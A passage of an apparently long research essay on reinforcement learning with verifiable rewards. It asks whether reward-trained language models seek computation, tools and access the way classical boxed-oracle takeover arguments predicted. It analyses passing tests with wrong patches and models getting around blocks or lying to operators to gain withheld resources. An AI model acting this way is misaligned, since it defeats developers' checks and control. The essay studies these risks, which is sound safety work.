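Tests therefore tend to err by accepting wrong programs. When researchers enlarged the tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by a factor of 80, measured success rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, according to Gupta and Joshi. Larger test sets can also reject correct programs. On MBPP, a similar benchmark, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were actually wrong. The survey also reports an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, repeated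 attempts produced a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. This figure comes from a deliberate search for gaps in the tests. A model in training may or may not find them, and the damage from a checker's errors depends largely on whether it does.

### A proof that the proof checker accepts

Formal proof offers the strongest guarantee. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people write both the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) calls the kernel the "trust boundary", because a proof that passes is mathematically certain to establish the formal statement. However, the formal statement may still not say what the mathematician meant.

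A translator can change a theorem's meaning with a small slip, such as declaring a variable as a natural number instead of an integer. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, so a theorem about differences may no longer mean what was intended. The translation may also leave out a condition or weaken the conclusion. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) therefore treats a statement's faithfulness separately from whether Lean accepts the proof, and compares the riskiest statements with the mathematics by hand.

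Some formal theorems are true only because their assumptions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formalisation of a published result about the zeros of Fresnel integrals, which are functions used in optics. The formalisation passed a faithfulness check that translated the code back into ordinary mathematics, but two of its assumptions were contradictory, so a proof of the theorem established nothing about the integrals. The developers then built a test that replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions are probably contradictory.

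Research mathematics raises a further difficulty, since a new proof often relies on published results that nobody has formalised. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) proves part of a conjecture in geometry, and its Lean version at first took such results as assumptions. Its authors had an agent based on GPT-6 Astra test these assumptions for several hours by trying to refute one of them or to prove a stronger theorem than the authors believed possible. The audit found that one assumption didn't match its published source, and that another matched its source but the source was wrong. The authors then removed assumptions one by one by proving them in Lean.

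A proof checker nevertheless comes closest to the oracle's original purpose. It needs no answer key, so a developer can reward a model for proving a conjecture that nobody has proved. A numerical checker can't verify a new answer without a reference, and tests can verify a new program only as far as they cover what it should do. When a proof passes the checker but doesn't answer the intended question, the cause is usually that people stated the question wrongly, which could also happen with an oracle.

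### Does the training add ability?

The oracle in the thought experiments maximises its reward, and Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent. Actual training falls far short of maximising reward. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared six RLVR algorithms on mathematics problems. The trained models still did not reliably solve many problems that the base model could sometimes solve. Their accuracy with one attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the share of problems that the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts. Even on the training questions, accuracy in one run rose only from 26.1% to 42.5%.

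More broadly, they claim that current RLVR adds no fundamentally new reasoning. They measure *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance per attempt on each of two problems, and training raises the chance to 90% on the first and lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt, the average success rate rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one.

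Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with few attempts, but base models overtook them with many. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's worked reasoning improved at every number of attempts.

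Lucky guesses could explain the result, since a model with 256 attempts may reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes this objection and counts a problem as solved only if the reasoning is correct too. On this measure, training helped at every number of attempts. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest solved problems by hand, and in 24 of 25 grade-school problems the base model had produced at least one correct chain of thought. They checked too few problems to settle the matter for mathematics. Lucky guesses are a less likely explanation for the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

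Stranger evidence for the same view comes from rewards that contain no information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, by 21.4 points on a set of competition problems, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Other model families gained little or got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have seen the problems before, since it could reconstruct more than half of them from their first 60%. The experiment is therefore as much a warning about that model and benchmark as it is evidence about the method.

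More recent work has looked inside the models. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that training mostly amplifies lines of reasoning that are already dominant in its earliest stages. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes the distribution of outputs but not the model's internal representation of arithmetic errors. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that appear to develop only during training. However, the features given as examples respond to phrases such as "we can write" and to the template for a final answer, so they seem to reflect habits of presentation more than new mathematics.

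The best case for new ability, made in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), is that a model can practise simple steps on problems it can solve and then combine them in ways it never showed before. If a problem takes twenty steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts. For practical purposes it can't solve the problem, even though it can do every step. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model solves the problem 36% of the time.

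Pass-or-fail training still needs an occasional success to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) says this is why ordinary RLVR gets stuck at the base model's limit, and argues that a suitable sequence of problems can move that limit. A 2026 review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, takes the sensible middle position that training sharpens abilities where the base model already succeeds and may produce new ones near the edge of its competence.

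The dispute affects how much of the old argument still applies. If Yue and colleagues are right, the reward only selects among behaviours the base model can already produce. It can't reinforce a plan to take over a data centre unless the model tries something similar in training, and developers could learn a good deal about what training might amplify by sampling the base model a few hundred times. This is only partly reassuring, since base models learn from text full of people acquiring money, computers and access. If training can also combine familiar steps into new strategies, sampling the base model could miss them, and the system would be closer to the oracle of the thought experiments, which finds routes to a right answer that its makers hadn't considered. Neither view shows that a model would be inclined to take such a route.

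### One reward or many?

Another objection is that current training is too varied to count as maximising a single, clearly defined reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports in which large-scale training combines programmatic checks with scores from models and from *rubrics* (lists of criteria for a good response). *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which combining verifiable and rubric rewards did better than using either alone.

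Some of these mixtures barely resemble an oracle's reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents that write research reports, and a language model judges how well each report meets its rubric. This score has a weight of 0.5 in the reward, format and citations have 0.2 each, and use of the search tool has 0.1. If every term runs from 0 to 1, a report that fails the whole rubric can still earn 0.5 from the other terms, as much as a report that meets the whole rubric and scores 0 on everything else.

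*DeepSeek-R1* describes a more common arrangement, in which models of helpfulness and safety scored only general requests. The developers also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language, although this slightly lowered its performance. The training run therefore had many aims, but the reward on a mathematics problem depended mainly on the right answer. This makes the objection stronger for the run as a whole than for the individual question. It still applies somewhat to the question, because all the training changes the same weights, and caution learned on general requests may carry over to mathematics.

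Training raises the total reward, so adding terms removes the incentive to seek resources only if at least one term falls when the model does something unwanted. The oracle could raise its expected reward by 0.009 by taking over a second computer, so a safety penalty of 0.1 would outweigh the gain if the scorer caught the takeover more than 9% of the time. DeepSeek's safety model read the reasoning as well as the answer, which makes it more likely to catch a plan that the model being trained writes down. But the developers applied it only to general requests, so it didn't check the reasoning on mathematics problems.

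## What changes when the system can reason at length and use tools?

A classical oracle affects the world only by answering. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the danger with a diagram of a single answer. After someone asks a question, the oracle picks one output from a list *o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ, *e*. Most outputs end the episode, but at least one, *e*, eventually leads people to release the oracle. Release brings the highest possible reward, so an oracle that maximises reward picks *e*. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that such an output exists, without claiming to know it, and that the oracle has unlimited intelligence, because a design that is safe in the worst case should also be safe in easier ones.

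The diagram leaves out any thinking before the output. It also assumes a perfect box, so nothing the oracle does can affect the world until it answers. Since *e* is the oracle's answer, the oracle can't use it to improve that answer.

A model with tools can act many times before it answers. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, express the difference through the *horizon* *T*, the number of decisions in an episode. If a whole response counts as one decision, ordinary training has *T* = 1, and training with tools has *T* > 1. At step *t* the world is in a state *s*ₜ, and the model sees only part of it. The model takes an action *a*ₜ, and the next state follows with a probability that depends on both:

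$$s_{t+1} \sim P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

A tool call, unlike plain text, can bring in new information or change something outside the model. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the model reads the goal and an observation, writes a chain of thought, acts, and receives the next observation. It receives a reward only at the end, for success. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) also gives one score between 0 and 1 after the last turn.

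Suppose a model with access to Python is asked how many prime numbers there are below one million. It might half remember a figure, write a short program to check it, read the output (78,498), and answer. The Python interpreter has then done part of the computation before the model receives any reward.

The reward still depends on one answer, but the system can improve that answer by gaining computing power, information or access early in the episode. Even a system concerned only with the present question therefore has a reason to gather these resources, if its actions can reach them. In the classical argument, a sealed oracle first had to persuade somebody to help, but a system with tools may be able to get resources directly. Armstrong and O'Rourke's short list of safe answers wouldn't prevent this, because a model that could answer only "yes" or "no" could still send many web requests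 before answering.

An older online essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that the freedom to act makes a system better at answering questions as well as at getting things done. A system that can act can also choose not to, so it should never do worse than one that can't, and it does better wherever acting helps. The essay adds that the system needs enough data to learn which actions are useless, and a long enough horizon to make up for what it loses by trying them.

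### When is a step worth taking?

Suppose that a pass earns 1 and a failure 0. Let *p* be the chance of passing if the model answers now, *q* the chance if it first takes some further step and then continues as well as it can, and *c* the expected cost of that step in reward, including any later steps it leads to. The step is worth taking if

$$q - p > c$$

*q* should include the risk of running out of time, because that risk lowers the chance of passing. It should also include the value of whatever the step makes possible later. For example, reading a program's manual doesn't answer a question about primes, but it may allow the model to run the program correctly.

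In the prime-number example, suppose the model would be right 40% of the time from memory, and each tool call or request costs 0.02. The chances below are invented for illustration:

| Step | Chance of passing | Gain | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking longer | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Running a program | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Searching the web | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
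| Asking for permission to run programs | 0.695 | 0.295 | 0.03 | 0.265 |

Thinking longer helps the system only a little when it is asked how many primes there are below one million. A standard approximation, *n* divided by its natural logarithm, gives about 72,400, which can rule out a wild guess but doesn't give the exact count. With tools, the system can run a program to count the primes exactly or search for a published figure.

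The last row assumes that the model can't yet run programs or search, and that the operator agrees to its request half the time. The chance of passing is then 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.695. The request takes 0.02 off the reward, and running the program, which happens half the time, takes off another 0.02. If the model already had Python, permission to use it would add nothing. Once a program has raised the chance to 0.99, a search can add at most 0.01, which is less than the deduction for searching. The incentive to seek more access is therefore strongest when the question is hard and the model's current tools are poor.

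Training can favour the step even if the model never does this calculation. Suppose four of eight attempts run a program and three of them pass, while only one of the other four passes. The average reward is 0.5, so group-relative training gives each pass an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. This makes three of the attempts that ran a program more likely and one less likely, and does the reverse for the attempts that didn't. Running programs becomes more common, even if the model doesn't think about reward in any attempt. A request for permission might be worth 0.265, but training can't reinforce it until the model happens to make one.

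Reinforcement learning increased tool use in some experiments and reduced it in others. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a model practised Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Training raised its successful tool calls from below one per attempt to about one, and its accuracy also improved. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), average use of visual tools fell from about 0.63 calls per example to between 0.10 and 0.12 within 300 training steps. The paper concludes that the model had learned to call tools only when they helped. That is plausible, but training would not consistently encourage or discourage calls that neither helped nor hurt. A fall this steep suggests that many calls were harmful, perhaps because they returned errors or misleading results.

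Thinking and tool use can also support each other. *PRIOR* (2026) found that after reinforcement learning, average reasoning before the first tool call grew from 306 to 391 tokens in one model and from 266 to 385 in another. The paper infers that such reasoning tends to lead to correct answers, though a before-and-after comparison can't establish that it was the cause. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that agents that thought at length and called tools sparingly did better than those that made quick, frequent calls. More than 70% of the careful agents' calls succeeded.

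### Why a reset comes too late

Erasing a classical oracle's memory between questions wouldn't stop it from gathering resources before it answered, but it had few ways to do so because it was sealed. A model with tools can run a program, use the result and collect the reward before its memory is erased.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes what a stronger guarantee would need. Its theoretical agent, BoMAI, sits in a closed room and chooses actions only for the reward of the current episode. It can't gain power outside until the door opens, and by then the episode is over and its rewards can't change. Outside power is therefore useless to BoMAI, and any power it does seek stays within the room. A later version of the argument, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), stresses that the agent must also believe that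 outside power can't affect its reward, since an agent with a false picture of its room might still try to influence the outside.

Neither the short-sighted reward nor the closed room works without the other. If BoMAI could search the web, it could send a message out of the room and get help back before the door opened. Even an agent that cared only about the current episode would then have a use for outside power.

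### Limits within the episode

The most direct way to limit what the model can do is to make the relevant action unavailable in its environment. If the machine has no network connection, the model can't search the web, however much a search would help. This limit holds only as long as the environment is actually closed.

A token limit restricts both how long a model can think and how many tool calls it can make. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims, adds a penalty that starts at a threshold and grows steadily as the response approaches the hard limit. But token counts are a poor measure of computation. A fifty-token program can make another machine perform billions of operations, so a tight token limit may favor outside computation over thinking. Developers also have to limit the computing resources these programs can use.

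Developers can also penalize the steps a model takes. *CARE-PO* (2026) distinguishes budgets that developers impose on a finished model, without changing its weights, from penalties in the training reward. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) needed such a penalty because its main reward counted how many of the expected tool calls a model had made, and extra calls could only raise that count. The penalty allows a few extra calls, so a task that should take four calls incurs no penalty until the seventh.

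It is hard to choose the right penalty for tool calls. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training may teach a model to avoid tools altogether. One earlier method, OTC, compares each attempt with the correct attempt in its group that made the fewest calls. *CARE-PO* objects that this standard shifts with the model's behavior: if every correct attempt makes ten calls, ten becomes the standard. *AdaTIR* (2026) adjusts the penalty to the difficulty of the question. It reports 44.4% fewer tool calls than its baseline on the 2024 AIME, with accuracy 6.6 percentage points higher, whereas OTC lost accuracy. However, OTC's models could make three calls per question and AdaTIR's only one, which weakens the comparison.

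Some developers do the reverse and reward steps. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), success earns 1, failure earns −1, and each turn with a valid tool call adds 0.1, up to a total of 1. If the bonus counts in full, an extra call below that cap raises the expected reward even when it lowers the chance of success by almost 5 percentage points, because a 5-point drop reduces the expected reward by 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. The cap is meant to discourage meaningless calls.

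Penalizing every tool call reduces computation but does little to prevent unwanted access, because the penalty is the same whether the model uses its own calculator or somebody else's server. In the prime-number example, a penalty of 0.02 is enough to stop a redundant search, but it barely affects a request for permission that brings a gain of 0.295.

Short tasks remove a different incentive, which is to invest. Suppose a model has at most 100 steps, and it can spend 10 of them getting a faster machine that halves the remaining work. On a task that needs 150 steps, the machine lets it finish in 85 instead of failing. On a task that needs 15, it finishes in time without the machine. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) speculates that an optimal agent with a very long horizon would tend to seek nearly all available resources. This doesn't predict what a trained language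 model will do, but it is a reason to watch the incentive as episodes grow longer. Discounting within the episode would weaken the incentive, but the basic form of GRPO doesn't do this. Developers are also unlikely to keep tasks short, since they want agents that can finish long projects.

### What designers provide, leave open or withhold

A right answer earns the same reward whether it comes from the model's own Python tool or from a stranger's server. Evidence that a system used more resources therefore says little until one knows whose they were and how it got them. There are three levels:

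- **Use of what the designers provided.** The model counts the primes with the Python tool that came with the task.
- **Use of what they left open by accident.** The designers meant the model to work offline but forgot to block the network, and it finds the figure on a website.
- **Acquisition of what they withheld.** The model has instructions to stay offline, and it gets around a block or gives an operator a false reason to remove it.

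Whether a resource was left open by accident or withheld depends partly on what information the system had. An unblocked connection is an oversight if nobody mentioned the network, but using it breaks a rule if the instructions forbade it. An operator who grants a model's honest request for access has provided the resource, but a model that gets the same access by lying has acquired something the operator would have withheld.

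When a model uses tools more over the course of training, as in *Learning to Use Tools*, it is using tools that the designers provided. This shows that training can strengthen a useful step, but not how the model would behave when a tool is withheld. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position* that agents should call external tools only when they can't complete a task reliably by their own reasoning. This would prevent a good deal of waste, but it doesn't address which tools an agent is permitted to use. A model that can't answer a question with what it has may need a withheld database, and the proposed rule wouldn't forbid using it.

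Classical writers on oracle AI feared that an oracle would acquire what people had withheld from it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried that it would take control of real-world resources, and Armstrong and O'Rourke's diagram shows an oracle gaining freedom from its box through the output *e*. They hoped for an oracle that thought hard on its own hardware. Accidental openings concerned them mainly because a superintelligent oracle would find and exploit them. A present-day model can also use such an opening without looking for it, for example when it runs a routine command to download a software package and the connection happens to work.

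## Is a longer chain of thought a way of seeking compute?

A model without tools can still get more computation for a hard question by writing a longer chain of thought. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, plus a little more as the text gets longer, so reasoning for 8,000 tokens takes at least four times as much computation as reasoning for 2,000. The tokens also serve as memory, because the model can read all of them before it writes the next one. If a reward for right answers makes this reasoning longer, the old prediction about oracles seems to have come true on a small scale.

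### Responses that grew and responses that shrank

R1-Zero, whose responses grew to thousands of tokens during training, made this growth famous in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, accuracy and response length both jumped when the developers doubled the token limit at step 8,200. The model also suddenly began to write "wait" far more often as it rechecked its work. DeepSeek-AI took this as a sign that the model was learning to solve problems by thinking for longer. The jump suggests that the old limit had been cutting off useful reasoning, but a comparison run under that limit would be needed to show how much of the later gain came from the higher one.

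Growth can be much faster. Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025), in *Sample More to Think Less*, describe the training of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-weight model from Microsoft. Its responses grew from about 4,000 to 14,000 tokens in only 100 steps of GRPO. The starting model had already learned to write long solutions by imitating OpenAI's o3-mini. The benefit varied a good deal between benchmarks:

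| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average tokens before | Average tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 64.2% | 72.4% | 10,900 | 14,800 |
| AIME 2024 | 72.2% | 77.7% | 10,100 | 13,300 |
| GPQA | 67.0% | 67.5% | 6,600 | 10,700 |

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model wrote 62% more and its score rose by half a percentage point. The reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems, so the model seems to have carried over the habit of writing at greater length to questions where it hardly helped.

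In some experiments, training on code has made responses shorter instead of longer. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response of two open models became shorter during training, whether or not the researchers added errors to the rewards. Early in training, some responses were repetitive, and some used up the token budget before reaching an answer. In *CodeReasoner*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict what a program will do. They first taught the models to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, which can produce overlong and repetitive chains of thought. GRPO then made the reasoning shorter and more accurate. A response that never reaches an answer gets no reward, so rewarding correctness can also shorten reasoning.

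Training sometimes hardly changes the length of the chain of thought. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), every trained model averaged between 433 and 557 tokens on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 466 for the base model.

The training algorithm also affects response length. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the same model of images and text twice, changing only the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates. Responses grew longer with GRPO but became much shorter with group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a variant that treats each response as a single unit. GSPO's effect depended on the training questions. It shortened responses when the researchers used a broad set of questions about charts, diagrams and science, but lengthened them when they added harder mathematics problems.

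*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward instead. Its preferred reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reference answer after its reasoning. Under this reward, chains of thought shrank at first in every setting. They recovered on mathematics problems with checkable answers but stayed very short on tasks with long, free-form answers, where the model did about as well as one that had learned to answer without reasoning. Bonuses for length preserved the reasoning but hurt performance. Chains of thought did not shrink this way on the checkable problems under an ordinary pass-or-fail reward.

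### When thinking longer pays

Suppose a model solves 40% of problems of a certain kind when it writes 2,000 tokens and 55% when it writes 8,000. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the expected rewards are 0.40 and 0.55, so training makes long attempts more common, just as it makes useful tool calls more common.

A price of 0.03 per 1,000 tokens reverses the choice:

| | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
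|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Price of the tokens | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Expected reward after the price | 0.34 | 0.31 |

The extra 6,000 tokens add 0.15 to the expected reward before any token penalty, so the longer attempt has the higher expected reward whenever the penalty is below 0.025 per 1,000 tokens. Basic RLVR has no token penalty.

Cutting a model's reasoning short shows that long reasoning does help on hard problems. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-weight reasoning model on the 2024 AIME. It scored 55.3% with a limit of 32,768 tokens and 39.3% with a limit of 8,192. This gap of 16 percentage points exaggerates the value of the extra tokens, because the shorter limit interrupts a model that has learned to reason at length. After the researchers trained the model under the shorter limit, it scored 51.7%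 within that limit and 54.4% with the longer one, a gap of less than 3 points.

Comparing responses to different questions can mislead, since hard questions cause both longer responses and more errors. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore compared responses to the same question, using the 2025 AIME questions that Phi-4-reasoning-plus sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. On 72% of these questions, the longer responses were more likely to be wrong. This doesn't prove that the extra thinking caused the errors, because a model that makes a mistake early may keep writing when nothing it tries works.

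But it does make the growth harder to explain by correctness alone. GRPO also compares attempts at the same question, so if the longer attempts are usually the wrong ones, rewarding right answers should make responses shorter. The 72% comes from a finished model on test questions, and the pattern may have been different during training, but the figure is a good reason to look for another cause.

### How an average favours long wrong answers

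GRPO's original formula divides each attempt's contribution by its length. With the advantages from the example of 17 × 24, +1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one, each token gets the following push, in thousandths:

| | Response of 1,000 tokens | Response of 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1.73 | +0.43 |
| Wrong answer | −0.58 | −0.14 |

Training thus discourages the long wrong answer only a quarter as strongly as the short one, and encourages the short right answer four times as strongly as the long one. The division therefore favours shorter answers when the model is right and longer ones when it is wrong. On problems that the model usually gets wrong, the preference for longer answers can increase the average response length without improving accuracy.

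Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and argued that it might explain part of the growth that others had attributed to better reasoning. They tested a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, on a 1.5-billion-weight model with competition problems and a pass-or-fail reward. Responses grew under both versions as the reward rose. They kept growing under the original formula after improvement had slowed, but the corrected one kept their length under control. On benchmarks, the corrected version also made wrong answers much shorter without losing accuracy. The formula therefore caused some of the growth, though some also came with real improvement. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. That division gives extra weight to questions that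 the model almost always or almost never gets right, which may also affect length.

Other researchers had reproduced R1-Zero's growth in response length with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that uses a second network. PPO's formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues examined five open-source implementations and found that all five did, so the reproductions may not be independent confirmation. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every stretch of text has the same length. However, PPO in its usual form also subtracts a penalty at each token for moving away from the reference model, and *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that the accumulated penalty may discourage long responses.

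GSPO also divides by length, but here the bias shortens responses. The algorithm discards updates from responses whose probability has already moved too far, and with the usual settings it discards more wrong responses than right ones. The right ones therefore dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the shortest of them. Liu, Yin and colleagues cancelled the division by multiplying each response's contribution by its length. Responses then grew faster, whereas removing the bias from the other algorithm had restrained their length. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME was up to 2.9% higher than with GSPO for one model and 6.9% for another.

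The two groups disagree about how much the bias matters in GRPO itself. Liu, Yin and colleagues think it has little effect there because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. The Dr. GRPO experiment is evidence against this, though with a small model. Responses can also grow without the bias, as they did in Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Its developers averaged over all tokens together instead of within each response, and gave long right answers a smaller reward, yet responses more than tripled in length. Shrivastava and colleagues hypothesize that averaging over all tokens together gives more total credit to long right answers, and so reinforces the wordiness that the model had learned by imitation.

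### What shorter reasoning costs

If the extra tokens were all useful, penalizing them would lower accuracy. The obvious penalty is a fixed amount per token, as in the worked example, but combined with GRPO it can teach the model to fail quickly. Suppose that all eight attempts at a question fail, four after 1,000 tokens and four after 3,000. Without a penalty, the model learns nothing from the group. With a penalty of 0.03 per 1,000 tokens, the rewards are −0.03 and −0.09. Their mean is −0.06 and their standard deviation is 0.03, so the short failures get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, the same advantages that right and wrong answers get when half the attempts succeed.

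Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found this kind of damage at every price they tried. Their own method, GR³, multiplies the reward *r* by a factor that depends on length:

$$\hat r_i = \frac{r_i}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

Here ℓᵢ is the length of the attempt, ℓ̄ is the average length of the attempts at the same question, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is 1, a right answer earns 0.5 at average length, 0.67 at half that length, and 0.33 at twice that length. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length. Each attempt is compared only with others at the same question, so answers to hard questions can still be long.

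Li, Lou and colleagues compared several methods after 800 training steps:

| Method | AIME 2024 score | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a penalty | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| No credit beyond about 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| No credit beyond about 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Penalty on right answers only, weaker | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
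| Penalty on right answers only, stronger | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| GR³ | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

The 4,000-token threshold lowered the AIME score by 8.5 points but the score on the easier MATH500 by less than 1 point. A single threshold for all questions therefore removes reasoning where the model most needs it. Penalizing only right answers avoids rewarding quick failures, but it left the model reasoning too little on MATH500, where the stronger version of this penalty lowered the score by almost 27 points. GR³ used 32% fewer tokens than plain GRPO on the AIME and 58% fewer on MATH500, and it scored higher on both. These results come from GR³'s developers and from a single point in training, so the size of its advantage is less certain than the finding that a model can do without many of its tokens.

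Shrivastava and colleagues reached a similar result without changing the reward. Their method samples up to 24 attempts at a question instead of 8, keeps at most the 8 shortest, and trains the model only on those. With accuracy roughly unchanged, it removed 46% to 71% of the tokens that GRPO had added to the starting model's responses, depending on the benchmark. A version that kept the attempts with the most reward per token removed 71% to 85%. On the 2025 AIME, GRPO had added about 3,900 tokens, so removing 46% of them shortens the average response from 14,800 to about 13,000 tokens. Both versions require more computation during training.

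In more than half of the problems in Mu and colleagues' training set, all eight attempts earned the same reward, which teaches the model nothing. When all eight were right, the researchers gave extra reward to the shorter attempts so that the model could still learn from the problem. The model then reasoned more efficiently with no loss in overall performance. Saving tokens on these problems is sensible because further checking has little to gain when the model always gets the answer right.

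Rewards that score more than correctness can also encourage longer reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) scored a model's reasoning about sound recordings against a list of criteria. Longer reasoning can satisfy more criteria, even when it is repetitive or invented, so the researchers added a penalty that rises with every token.

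### Are notes extra brainpower?

People debating oracles had trouble defining extra computation long before reasoning models existed. In an early online discussion, one participant proposed an oracle that could do nothing to get into a better position to answer. It couldn't run experiments, expand its brainpower or ask what a question meant, and could only give its best guess from what it already knew. Another participant asked whether a person who writes notes on paper is expanding their brainpower. The second participant admitted that notes are a long way from turning matter into computers, but said that an AI that turned the Earth into memory storage would be about as bad as one that turned it into computers. The first participant replied that the oracle could run any simulations it liked inside its box, but could do nothing outside it except give its output.

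A chain of thought is much like notes on paper. Under the original proposal, writing one counts as the model expanding its brainpower. The revised version allows it, because the writing stays on the machine that the developers gave the model.

There is a real case for calling a longer chain of thought compute seeking, because more computation raises the chance of a right answer on hard problems, the reward doesn't penalise it, and training makes the model use more. R1-Zero wrote longer responses when its token limit was raised, though nothing rewarded it for doing so. Li, Lou and colleagues say that models write unnecessarily long chains of thought to make a correct answer marginally more likely. Bostrom's oracle does the same when it raises its confidence from 99% to 99.9%.

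The main objection to calling a longer chain of thought compute-seeking is that the developers grant the tokens. They choose the limit, pay for the hardware and usually want the model to think for longer. DeepSeek-AI itself doubled R1-Zero's limit. A model that reasons up to its limit takes nothing that its developers withheld, much as a student who uses all three hours of a three-hour exam takes no extra time. The worrying kind of seeking would be like the student putting back the clock.

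Response length is also poor evidence of whether the reward favours more computation, because with the same reward it grew under GRPO and collapsed under GSPO. The reflective style that fills many long responses also predates reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the base model behind R1-Zero already wrote things like "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero did so more often, but its responses with such reflection weren't necessarily more accurate. Much of the growth therefore looks like training strengthened a partly useful habit that the base model already had.

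Wasted tokens prove little against the label "seeking compute", because a reward that doesn't penalize length gives a system no incentive to save them. The half-point gain on GPQA therefore doesn't settle the question. But such a reward can't explain why the system writes useless tokens, since it doesn't encourage them either.

The label is accurate if "seeking" means only that training favours more computation where it raises the reward. That sense supports two premises of the old argument, that more computing power helps and that nothing in the reward discourages using it. In the stronger sense, a model would have to try to get computation it hasn't been given, for example by changing its own token limit or diverting hardware from another job. Researchers could test for an intermediate sense by letting a model buy extra tokens at a price stated in the question. In the worked example, a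 model that weighed computation against reward would buy the extra 6,000 tokens at 0.02 per 1,000 but decline them at 0.03. A model that merely tended to write at length would probably buy them at either price.

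## What happens when the answer can be looked up?

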